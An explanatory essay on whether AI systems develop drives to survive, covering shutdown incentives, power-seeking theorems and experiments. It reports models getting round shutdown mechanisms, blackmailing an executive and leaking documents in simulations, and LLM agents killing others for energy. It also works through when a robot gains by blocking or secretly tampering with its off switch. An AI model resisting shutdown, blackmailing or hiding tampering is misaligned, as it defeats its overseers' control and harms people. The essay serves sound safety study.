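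Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from extra rewards, and that these rewards matter less as agents become more capable. Every real agent has limits, so some extra rewards may always be useful, but engineers can often remove a limit instead of adding a reward to compensate for it. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to do many things right before scoring any points, and early learning programs scored almost nothing. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues got past the average human score by rewarding their program for reaching unfamiliar screens. But an agent rewarded for surprise may stay in front of a television showing random noise, because it can never predict the picture. Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and colleagues published in 2021, did far better without a reward for novelty. It recorded the places it had reached,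 returned to promising ones and explored from there. It still favoured places it had seldom visited when choosing where to start.

Natural selection supplied none of these rewards. Singh and colleagues searched a list of candidate reward functions, whereas David Ackley and Michael Littman had evolved theirs in 1991. Sorg, Lewis and Singh's *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010) uses gradient steps to improve the reward function during a single agent's lifetime. Evolution is one way to find a useful drive, but it is seldom the most efficient way for an engineer who can measure success directly.

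### One reward or many

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) takes a stronger view, proposing that maximising a single plain reward is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that only wants to be full has to perceive nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for winter and keep rivals from stealing its store. On this view, engineers need not provide a separate motive for each ability if the world is rich enough.

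The hypothesis leaves open how long the learning would take, which was the difficulty for the thirsty animals. In "Scalar Reward Is Not Enough" (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues made a different objection, that combining rewards into a single number obscures what went into it. If a robot earns 3 for a delivery and loses 3 for damage on the way, its total is the same as if it had stayed at home. A robot that learned only from totals would have to learn again if its owner became more concerned about damage, whereas one that tracked deliveries and damage separately could change how it weighed them. Zack Dulberg and colleagues (2023) found something similar for drives when they gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete over the next action. Yoshida and colleagues report that this arrangement was more efficient in complex environments.

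Rewards also have a mathematical limit, which David Abel and colleagues described in "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (2021). Two of the co-authors, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, also co-wrote *Reward is enough*. Suppose a robot should paint two rooms, one red and the other blue, and it doesn't matter which is which. If its reward depends only on the room it is in and the colour it uses, both arrangements can be best only if red and blue earn the same reward in each room. But then painting both rooms red is just as good. The problem disappears if the robot remembers the first colour and the reward can depend on that memory.

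These criticisms are evidence against the idea that a single reward number is enough for any learner, however simple. They give engineers reasons to think harder about the form of the reward and what a system remembers. But neither criticism implies that a machine needs hunger or fear. A robot that scores speed and damage separately can still have no more drive to survive than a chess program has.

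### Machines with something to lose

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio think machines lack a drive to survive. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they object that people who define intelligence as achieving goals rarely ask whose goals they are. They propose that an intelligent machine should put self-preservation above its other goals and have a soft body full of sensors, so that it can detect damage anywhere in its body. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they expect that a robot able to sense threats to its existence would have to develop feelings to guide it.

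A system can need energy without having self-preservation as a goal. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, an animal receives no reward for staying at its set point, so it gains no extra reward from living longer. A designer who wanted a machine to value its survival would have to add that goal separately.

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built a form of vulnerability into a network that recognises handwritten digits. Some digits could raise the network's learning rate, which is how much it changes its weights at each step, and others could lower it. At regular intervals the network identified a digit, tested on recent examples whether "ingesting" or rejecting it would make the network more accurate, and acted on the result. The researchers also swapped labels during training, so that images of a nine, for example, counted as zeros. With no swaps, an ordinary network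 with a fixed learning rate did slightly better. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the fixed network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable network kept improving.

The result is striking, but vulnerability probably does not explain it. A network facing constant change needs a higher learning rate, and this one could find it by trial. It could have run the same trials on the learning rate directly, without eating digits or being vulnerable to harm. Man and colleagues compared it with fixed and randomly wandering learning rates, but not with the standard methods that adjust the rate automatically. In their published outline of the program, the rate also changes by the amount the network predicted even when it misreads the digit, so a mistake does not cause the harm that is supposed to make the network careful.

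*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test, in which a simulated agent has to manage hunger, thirst and suffocation but senses these needs imperfectly. One version spread its attention evenly and read each internal signal correctly 65 per cent of the time. Another concentrated on whichever need it estimated to be most urgent, reading that signal correctly 90 per cent of the time and the others about 57 per cent. The version that concentrated on the most urgent need survived 41 per cent of trials, compared with 20 per cent for the version with even attention. The task was so hard that even a planner with a true model of the environment survived only about 66 per cent. An agent that concentrated on its least urgent need did worse than one that spread its attention evenly.

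All of these agents had the same needs, so the experiment compares ways of monitoring drives, not agents with and without them. An animal with several needs evidently benefits from attending to the most pressing one. On the easier layouts, where hunger was nearly always the main problem, a fixed rule to monitor hunger worked as well as choosing which need to monitor each time. Choosing worked better when hunger and thirst alternated as the more urgent need. A warehouse robot with one battery is more like the agents on the easier layouts.

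### Building in care for people

A robot that prioritizes its own survival might put it ahead of human survival. Man and colleagues raise this concern and repeat an answer from the 2019 proposal, which is to give such machines empathy too. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested how that might work. Two simulated agents each become hungry with a probability of 0.1 at every step, but only one can reach the food. At each step, that agent either eats or passes the food to its partner. Its drive is about 0.05 when it is well fed and 3.0 when it is hungry, so passing the food instead of eating it raises its expected drive by about 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29. If its drive covers only its own hunger, feeding its partner does nothing to offset that increase.

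Agents with this drive hardly ever shared, even when they could see that their partner was hungry. Yoshida and Man then added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own. Feeding a hungry partner now lowered the agent's total drive by about 1.47, well above what the agent lost by sharing, and it learned to share. In a larger version, the agent had to infer its partner's hunger from outward signs, which it learned to do by observing how its own signs varied with its own hunger. Pairs survived for about 350 steps when the agent could only read the signs, and for more than 2,600 when its partner's hunger also added to its own drive.

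Needs alone may not make AI kinder. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) suggests that models able to represent internal states may be less prone to harmful indifference, and proposes tests in which a model must rest or look for food even when this conflicts with its task. In Yoshida and Man's experiment, however, an agent with its own needs let its partner starve, even though it could see the partner's needs. Concern for the partner came entirely from an extra term that the researchers wrote into the drive.

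Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, hopes to learn from the brain what that term should be. His 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* distinguishes a large part of the brain that learns nearly everything during life, including the cortex, from a smaller innate part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that steers the learning. In an experiment that illustrates the division, rats learned that a squirt of revoltingly salty water followed the appearance of a certain lever, and they shrank from the lever. Researchers then gave them drugs that made them short of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although it had never brought them anything pleasant. They had learned that the lever signaled salt, and an innate system made salt attractive as soon as they lacked it.

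Byrnes thinks that human kindness depends partly on innate circuits like these, and that an AI that learned like a brain but lacked them could be ruthless. He wants researchers to learn how the circuits work and write something similar into an AI's reward function. The main objection is that nobody knows how they produce compassion, which Byrnes treats as an unsolved problem. A brain can measure the salt in its own blood, but it can't sense a friend's grief as directly. Designers would have to rely on outward signs such as tears and smiles, and a capable system might learn to produce the right signs without improving anyone's well-being.

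Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". He argued that a mother and her baby are the only example he knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one, but admitted that he did not know how to build such instincts. A baby also controls very little. Its crying gets it fed, but its mother decides where it lives, when it sleeps and what it may touch. Even if someone found a way to build AI like this, adults under that kind of care would be safe but would lose control of their lives. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton and argued for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency.

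Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton was describing a simplified version of what he himself had argued for years. In LeCun's design, a fixed module scores the outcomes the system predicts, and the system can act only by searching for the plan with the best score. Engineers would hardwire the objectives and guardrails, much as evolution hardwired instincts. He named submission to humans and empathy as the two main guardrails, with many simpler ones below them, such as not running people over. Later training could not weaken these guardrails, but they would still work only if the system recognised the situations they apply to. A robot that mistakes a person under a blanket for a pile of laundry can run them over even though its rule against doing so is unchanged.

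## Would an engineered system protect itself without a survival instinct?

LeCun doubts that machines will have a survival instinct, and without one there would be less for guardrails to prevent. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued this in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, without specifying the goal. Animals also have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured intelligence for helping them survive and breed. AI never went through natural selection, so they argue that engineers can build intelligence without the instinct.

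Their evidence from animals mostly concerns dominance. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live largely alone and the females do not seek to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted by the philosopher Maarten Boudry in an essay for Human Progress, similarly offers women as an example of an advanced intelligence that evolved without becoming a ruthless conqueror. Boudry adds in a footnote that women still have a strong instinct for self-preservation and do not let others tamper with their goals. Orangutans avoid death too. These examples suggest that intelligence does not require a wish to dominate, but a machine could resist its off switch without wanting to dominate anyone.

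The argument from evolution also has a logical gap, which the AI researcher Alexander Turner pointed out (writing as TurnTrout, in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*). Even if evolution always produces a survival instinct, something else might produce one too.

### What training selects

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) argues that evolution and AI development select different things. Evolution selects whole organisms. An animal that fails to maintain itself leaves no descendants, so survival comes before everything else. AI developers select weights, network designs, training methods and data, and they keep whatever performs well on the tasks they care about. They do not score a system on how long it lasts. Developers can also learn from a failed network how to improve the next one, whereas an animal that dies young contributes nothing.

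There may be no single entity to preserve. One product can call on dozens of models, running each only for a brief task. Copies of a deployed system can pool what they learn through shared updates, so the knowledge outlasts any single copy. Drexler concludes that current systems show "responsive agency", meaning they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role.

His argument is more qualified than his title. In a note, he accepts that systems may protect themselves for other reasons, including reinforcement learning, imitation of human writing, designs that maintain a goal over time, and commercial pressure. He calls this contingent agency and thinks engineers can deal with it because it comes from particular choices. He gives good reasons to expect no built-in drive to survive, but weaker ones to expect no self-protection, because training strengthens whatever helps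 with a task, and staying switched on often helps.

### Two kinds of goal

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry blames the confusion on the word "goal", which covers both the drives of an evolved creature, which hold in every context and come with a deep impulse to preserve itself, and the narrow, short-sighted target of a program, which depends on context. This is close to the distinction between cares and task targets, and Boudry thinks most stories of AI takeover conflate the two. His best example, in the Human Progress essay, is that no chess engine resists being unplugged just before checkmate, even though this prevents it from delivering checkmate.

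He is right about the engine, but its narrow target may not be the reason. The engine evaluates only moves on the board, with no representation of the plug and no action that would affect it. Suppose engineers gave it a camera and a mechanical arm, let visitors unplug it during some training games, and counted every unplugged game as a loss. Its target would still be to win the current game, but training would now favour guarding the plug.

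A system can protect itself without valuing its own survival. A suicide drone, for example, might dodge gunfire on its way to a target and then blow itself up, because both actions help it destroy the target.

Boudry's further claim that today's language models are completely indifferent to shutdown is too sweeping, because some models have bypassed a shutdown script in experiments. But he could fairly ask whether they were protecting themselves or finishing a task.

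### Staying on as a means

An *instrumental goal* is one pursued because it helps achieve another goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used ideas from microeconomics to argue that almost any efficient goal-directed system would share some instrumental goals. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he expected such a system to make itself more efficient, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid being turned off. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the phrase refers to proposed behavioural tendencies, not biological instincts.

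The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that achieving certain intermediate goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He combined this with the view that intelligence and final goals are largely independent. Zador, LeCun and Drexler start from much the same view and infer that an intelligent machine need not want to survive. Bostrom infers that it may protect itself whatever its final goals are.

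The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the argument in a line about a robot sent to fetch coffee. Boudry quotes it as "You can’t fetch coffee if you’re dead." When LeCun posted his article on Facebook in September 2019, Russell replied with a small mathematical problem, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. It was a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the likely results and the rewards. The robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some probability, however small, that a person will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best policy includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

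LeCun answered that the robot no longer has a reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. He thought that only very foolish people would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, or leave themselves no way to add safeguards later, and he compared this to building cars without brakes. If the safeguards failed, he said, people could physically attack the machine or build another one solely to stop it. Zador objected that killing people is risky for a robot, because other people will retaliate, and that it would seldom be the best way to get coffee. Russell replied that it was the best way in the problem he had defined. Zador had also suggested that a very powerful robot could simply put a force field around its off switch, which Russell said was one of the things he wanted to prevent.

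Russell's mathematics is correct, but it assumes that pressing the button has no downside for the system. Zador objects to that assumption, and a simple calculation shows how much it matters.

### When avoiding shutdown pays

A robot has one parcel to deliver. If it keeps running, it succeeds with probability 0.9, but there is a 0.2 chance that a supervisor will switch it off before it arrives. Its chance of success is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.90 if it blocks the switch. If the robot's score counts only deliveries, avoiding shutdown adds 0.18 to its expected score, so blocking the switch is worthwhile only if the act of blocking lowers that score by less than 0.18.

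Blocking the switch might delay the robot. If the delay cut its chance of delivery to 0.7, it would do better to leave the switch alone and keep its 0.72 chance. Blocking the switch might also provoke the retaliation Zador describes. Suppose that with probability *r* the supervisor notices the blocked switch and pulls out the battery. The robot's chance of success is then 0.9 × (1 − *r*), which exceeds 0.72 only if *r* is below 0.2. A robot whose only goal is to deliver parcels therefore has no reason to interfere if people watch it closely.

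A longer job makes avoiding shutdown much more valuable. Suppose the robot must make a delivery every day for a year, and a shutdown on the first morning would be permanent. Avoiding that shutdown gains 0.2 × 0.9 × 365 = 65.7 deliveries on average. The robot could spend up to 73 days doing nothing but guarding its switch without lowering its average total. LeCun's point that a robot has no reason to protect itself after delivering the coffee is sound for a single cup, but a robot with an open-ended job always has more deliveries to make.

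The result also depends on how the robot scores a run that someone stops:

| Score for a stopped run | Leaves switch alone | Blocks switch | Gain from blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Success if another robot delivers the parcel (85% likely) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Credit of 0.9, the chance of success if it had continued | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Certain success | 0.92 | 0.90 | −0.02 |

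If the robot's goal is for the parcel to arrive, no matter who brings it, a reliable colleague who can deliver it removes nearly all of the robot's reason to stay on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes this point in general terms and adds that a system that prefers to continue will resist shutdown only if it has actions that can affect the shutdown and has learned to use them.

### Making interruption cost nothing

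Boudry proposes that engineers give machines conditional targets, which apply only while the machine is running and are always subject to further instructions. The table shows that such a target must give credit for a stopped run. If a stopped run counts as a failure, the robot still gains 0.18 by blocking the switch. If it earns the credit of 0.9, the robot gains nothing by blocking, and any drawback to blocking makes it a mistake.

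The credit also has to change with the robot's prospects. If the credit is fixed at 0.9 and the robot gets stuck in a ditch that lowers its chance of delivery to 0.3, the robot would do better by getting someone to switch it off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result, which Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under six assumptions, an agent will try to keep its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will try to get the button pressed if it has the opposite preference. One of the assumptions is that the agent doesn't object to tampering with the button in itself.

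David Thorstad, also a philosopher, replies with the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when he asks. The dog prefers to eat the thing, but its preference changes once he asks it to stop. A robot could likewise prefer to deliver its parcel unless someone tells it to stop. This is a sensible aim, but a robot that is merely indifferent to interruption has no reason to keep its off switch working, and might crush the switch under a pallet if that shortened its route.

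Boudry also suggests a rule that sets the reward to zero if the system ever resists shutdown. This leaves the incentive to resist in place and adds a penalty meant to outweigh it. If people detect the blocked switch with probability *d*, the robot's expected score from blocking it is 0.9 × (1 − *d*), so the penalty works only if *d* is above 0.2, and a robot that could hide its tampering would still gain from it.

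*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers the more radical idea of making shutdown the system's main goal. People would make it hard for the system to switch itself off, and promise to do so themselves once it had finished some useful work. A system too weak to switch itself off would do the work, while a dangerously strong one would switch itself off. The proposal is a counterexample to Russell's remark, in an interview quoted in the debate, that any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. But power can be useful even to a system that wants to be shut down, which makes the proposal hazardous. The system might blow up the world in order to shut itself down, or first create other powerful systems to make sure that it stayed off.

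An engineer can write any of these scoring rules into a planner like LeCun's, but training a network to follow one is much harder. Turner now warns against treating reward functions as specifications of goals, and he includes his own earlier work in that warning. A reward mostly determines how strongly the network learns from what it has just done, and doesn't by itself determine what the network ends up pursuing.

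If nobody switches the robot off mid-delivery during training, a tendency to deliver parcels earns the same reward as a tendency to deliver them only while people allow it, so training favours neither. To teach the second tendency, engineers would have to interrupt the robot during training, give it chances to interfere, and reward it for leaving the switch alone. Even then, they would know only how it behaved in the situations they had thought to include. For the same reason, a robot trained without any safeguard might never learn to guard its switch, since, as Drexler says, training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play.

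This weakens LeCun's comparison with brakes. Developers can't inspect what a large network has learned to pursue as reliably as a mechanic can check a car's brakes. LeCun argued that people can correct a bad objective after they notice the harm, and mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks. Russell answered that Facebook had therefore put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who moderated the exchange, thought the main question was whether people can make a machine's objectives match their own. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of success but Russell would not.

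### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The coffee robot is one invented case. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to establish how common such cases are. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state *s* and a discount factor γ, their formula is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)],

where *V*\* is the most discounted reward the system can collect from that state onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for the state itself, and E is the average over the reward functions the system might have. They subtract *R*(*s*) because the system is already in that state, and the fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step.

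Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A system that is off stays in one state forever, so its reward averages 1/2. A system that can move between two states and stay in either can settle in the better one. The larger of two random numbers averages 2/3, so this system has more power.

The main theorems concern the futures that different choices leave open. If the futures available after one choice include a relabelled copy of those available after another, the choice with more futures leads to at least as much power for most reward functions. If each choice also leads to a region the system could not otherwise reach, the choice with more futures tends to be optimal. "Most" here means that when you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the choice with more futures as favour the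 alternative.

For example, suppose a patient system will spend nearly all its time in one of four final states: switched off, or standing in one of three rooms. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states. Being off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and the best policy avoids shutdown in the other 18.

Turner and colleagues assume a finite number of states and a system that behaves optimally, and they don't predict when real machines might seek power. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour. Their result covers any decision-making method that people can redirect from one outcome to another by changing a setting, including any that depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes. But *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies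 the theory to trained systems only insofar as they optimise the reward function they learned from, and Turner now thinks it is misleading to assume that they do.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, attacks the counting. He imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network that the system can never leave, made up of harmless states such as counting different numbers of sheep. With three rooms and ten dream states, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 10 out of every 13 arrangements. By the same reasoning, most systems should choose to count sheep for ever, and engineers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible system would regard all the dream states as much the same, but then the number of states no longer shows what a system will do, and the argument about shutdown depended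 on that number.

He also argues that shuffling rewards reveals little about an actual agent. A man who would much rather help an old woman across the road than rob her would become a robber if someone swapped how much he valued each act. But his upbringing made those swapped values unlikely, so the example doesn't show that he was lucky to turn out honest. Designers similarly choose what to reward and which examples to show a system, so its values aren't random. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the theorems leave out these designers.

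The objection is persuasive against forecasts based on counting reward functions. It is much weaker against the argument about the delivery robot, which concerned one particular reward and one particular switch. In that case, the open question is what else the robot values, because an agent can forgo something useful when it cares more about other things. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

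He expects advanced systems to have such concerns, partly because language models already understand morality well. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused. This is weak evidence, because a model may answer a direct question correctly and still act differently during a long task. Thorstad also argues mainly against a much stronger claim, that machines will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. In his paper on shutdown, he says critics are unlikely to dispute that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene.

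### What matters once evolution is absent

Whether a machine without a survival instinct protects itself depends partly on how long its goal lasts. A reader of Boudry's essay objects that agents already pursue goals for about an hour, that this length is doubling about every seven months, and that agents with coherent long-term goals will soon follow. The trend is real, but METR's time horizons measure task difficulty, and an agent that can finish a twelve-hour repair may have no goal that extends to the next one. During the repair, though, an interruption would still keep it from finishing. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), from MIRI, a research institute that warns about advanced AI, argues that skill at long tasks goes with wanting in the behaviourist sense, which concerns what a system does and not what it feels. If so, an agent that can get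 round every other obstacle to a distant result may also try to get round being switched off.

An engineered system can protect itself from being switched off only if its plans extend to the off switch, which a chess engine's don't. Drexler recommends keeping the scope of plans small. Some models would draft plans, others would assess them, people would choose among them, and further models would carry out limited tasks under supervision. The plans would provide for their own revision, so a change of instructions would be part of the work. This looks like a good way to run a large project, but a company can save money by removing the people, and Drexler lists economic pressure among the possible causes of self-preserving behaviour.

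A system with a long-lasting target and access to its own switch may still accept shutdown if interruption doesn't count against it. Whether interruption counts against it is the hardest of the three conditions to check in a trained network, because the difference may not show until someone tries to turn the system off. For example, an agent's owners might tell it to maximise a company's profits indefinitely and let it manage the servers it runs on, when nobody ever interrupted it in training. If it has learned to pursue profit over the long run, it has a reason to keep those servers running, even without hunger or fear.

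## Do current language models have lasting motives, or do they act out roles?

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2025), the AI safety organisation Palisade Research tested whether language models would let themselves be switched off partway through a job. Across more than 100,000 trials, it gave thirteen models a simple task on a computer with a shutdown mechanism. Several leading models of 2025, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got round the mechanism and finished the task. Some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials, even though the instructions explicitly told them not to interfere. A reader of Boudry's essay at Human Progress quoted these results because they contradict his claim that language models are completely indifferent to shutdown.

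How often a model resisted shutdown depended a great deal on the prompt, including the strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown. Models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put general rules that normally take priority over what the user writes. An animal's desire to stay alive doesn't depend on how a threat is phrased, so this sensitivity to the prompt is evidence against a general survival motive.

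Boudry made much the same point in his reply to the reader. The same models that resist shutdown in one setup accept it in another, which he thinks looks like sophisticated role-play. He quoted the AI policy researcher Seb Krier, who holds that such behaviours are forms of role-play that depend on context, not stable "properties inherent to models".

### What role-play explains

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 pleads for its life while an astronaut removes its memory. Boudry, in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, remarks that HAL seems to want to survive, or at least performs the part very convincingly. Language models learned from text that includes many scenes like this one, so if a prompt describes a machine about to be shut down, a plea or a plot to prevent it is a likely continuation. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell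 and Reynolds, 2023) had already recommended describing chatbots as playing roles. This lets people use everyday words for apparent deception or self-awareness without crediting the model with human characteristics it lacks.

The reader at Human Progress objected that a model which resists shutdown even in some settings is not always indifferent to it. Boudry replied that ChatGPT can write a love letter without being in love. That is true, but a model that gets round a shutdown mechanism really does keep running, whether or not it has a motive. The reader argued that if a model avoids shutdown to finish a task, it cares about avoiding shutdown in whatever sense it cares about finishing the task. If it cares about neither and is only playing a part, then it is also only playing a part when it answers a question correctly.

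The rejoinder shows that the two behaviours need the same kind of explanation, but not that either involves caring, because a task target is enough to explain both. The models in Palisade's trials could have had no lasting wish to survive, as Boudry argues, and still not have been indifferent to shutdown while they had work to finish, as the reader argues.

A role can also last. In Anthropic's "persona selection model" (2026), a language model simulates a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the AI behaves. If that character sought the same thing in every conversation and gave up other things to get it, we could predict its behaviour as we would that of someone with a lasting motive. A young doctor may at first imitate her teachers' calm, but if she stays calm in emergencies for twenty years, we don't call it an act. People who explain language models' success by their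 mental states, whom Dung and Thormann (2026) call inflationists, can therefore accept that a model is playing a role. The dispute over motives depends on whether the motive disappears when the story changes.

Whether a model is acting out a role doesn't settle whether its behaviour is harmless. Boudry himself says that an AI without stable dispositions can cause havoc, and warns against giving one access to a computer or a bank account. If a model plays a blackmailer while it controls a real email account, a real person receives the threat. A model could also have a deep and lasting motive that does no harm, such as a concern for correct punctuation.

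### Blackmail at a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic tested sixteen models from several developers in a more elaborate story. Each model played an email assistant called Alex at an invented company. It learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and also that the executive had a secret he would not want known. In one version the model had been told to serve American interests, while the company and the replacement had a more global outlook. In another the model had no assigned goal, and the replacement would work towards the same ends as before, only better. Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model. These are some of the rates of blackmail, in per cent:

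| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 apparently used blackmail to protect its assigned goal, since it stopped altogether when replacement no longer threatened one. Claude Opus 4 is much harder to explain this way, because it blackmailed the executive nearly as often when it had no assigned goal to protect. This is the best evidence in the study for a motive to avoid replacement as such. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others questioned the claim that the new system had the same priorities, or reasoned that their removal must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes.

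In a third version, the emails guaranteed that the model would not be shut down or restricted, but the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal, and an apparent competitor asked for confidential documents. All sixteen models leaked them at least some of the time, GPT-4.1 in 99 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 4 per cent. Self-preservation is therefore not necessary for this kind of harm. Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, arranged in four opposing pairs. It leaked documents under every goal, at rates ranging from 84 per cent for individual autonomy to 2 per cent for putting ethical principles first. Since the model leaked documents for whichever of two opposite goals the prompt gave it, it was pursuing an assigned target and probably cared about neither goal.

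The threats and conflicts clearly made the difference. When Anthropic removed both, no model blackmailed anyone, and there was one leak in all the control runs. But the researchers had also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave more, and they closed off the honest alternatives. They acknowledge that they put the important facts close together, which may have implied that someone would use those facts, like a gun shown in the first act of a play. A model that is good at continuing stories would tend to continue this one that way.

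In 500 further runs, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real workplace. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real (21.4% of all runs), compared with 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in a test (64.8% of all runs). We would expect the opposite if the models misbehaved because they took the story for fiction.

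This counts against the simplest version of the role-play explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the gap suggests. The researchers did not decide which runs the model would treat as real, so whatever led it to blackmail may also have led it to call the situation real. Anthropic points out that a model's stated beliefs may not drive its behaviour. The model might also play another role, that of a well-behaved assistant, whenever it suspects a test.

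Claude Opus 4 showed one sign of a lasting motive, persistence against resistance. It still resorted to blackmail in 37 per cent of runs when directly instructed not to use personal affairs as leverage, down from 96 per cent without the instruction. The experiment gives little evidence about whether the motive lasts, since each run was a single episode and the model did not have to give up anything else it was seeking. When Anthropic published the study, it knew of no case of such blackmail outside its simulations.

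### Hunger in a simulated world

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents built on eight language models in a version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which creatures compete for food on a grid, without assigning them a goal. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and a food source supplied 50. Agents that ran out of energy died. The prompt described these rules and the available actions, which included sharing energy, reproducing and killing other agents for their energy, but did not ask the agents to survive. The agents still looked for food. In a run with plentiful food, agents built on GPT-4o-mini also reproduced, and their numbers grew exponentially.

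In a harsher test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, or about 20 more if it killed its neighbour. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and both Gemini models in 50 per cent, while the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials.

The researchers then added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. GPT-4o's change fits two explanations. Masumori and Ikegami take it as a hint that the earlier attacks came from a genuine survival instinct, perhaps because an agent in a game has no life to lose. But a model that is playing a part should also behave differently when the story changes.

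It may also be partly due to chance. All the reported percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials for each model and wording. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, six attacks across twelve trials would still split at least this unevenly about 8 per cent of the time.

Another test came closer to measuring whether models care about survival, by setting it against an assigned task. The agents had to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When it crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied only a third of the time, and GPT-4o spent many steps hesitating at the edge. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time.

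An agent may stop at the poison because it fears death, or because it expects to die before it can collect the treasure. The models that always complied made only about half as much progress north as they did on the safe route. A fairer test would let an agent complete the task by dying, like the drone that blows itself up at its target, so that only a wish to survive could hold it back.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human writing gives models rules of thumb about survival. This is plausible, and it would make the models' survival tendencies an indirect product of evolution. The setting also encouraged these tendencies. An example prompt lists the agent's parent and descendants and asks for its thoughts and feelings, which a model could reasonably treat as a cue to behave like a living creature. The three models that walked into the poison every time had no survival motive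 strong enough to outweigh a task stated in one sentence.

### Consistent preferences

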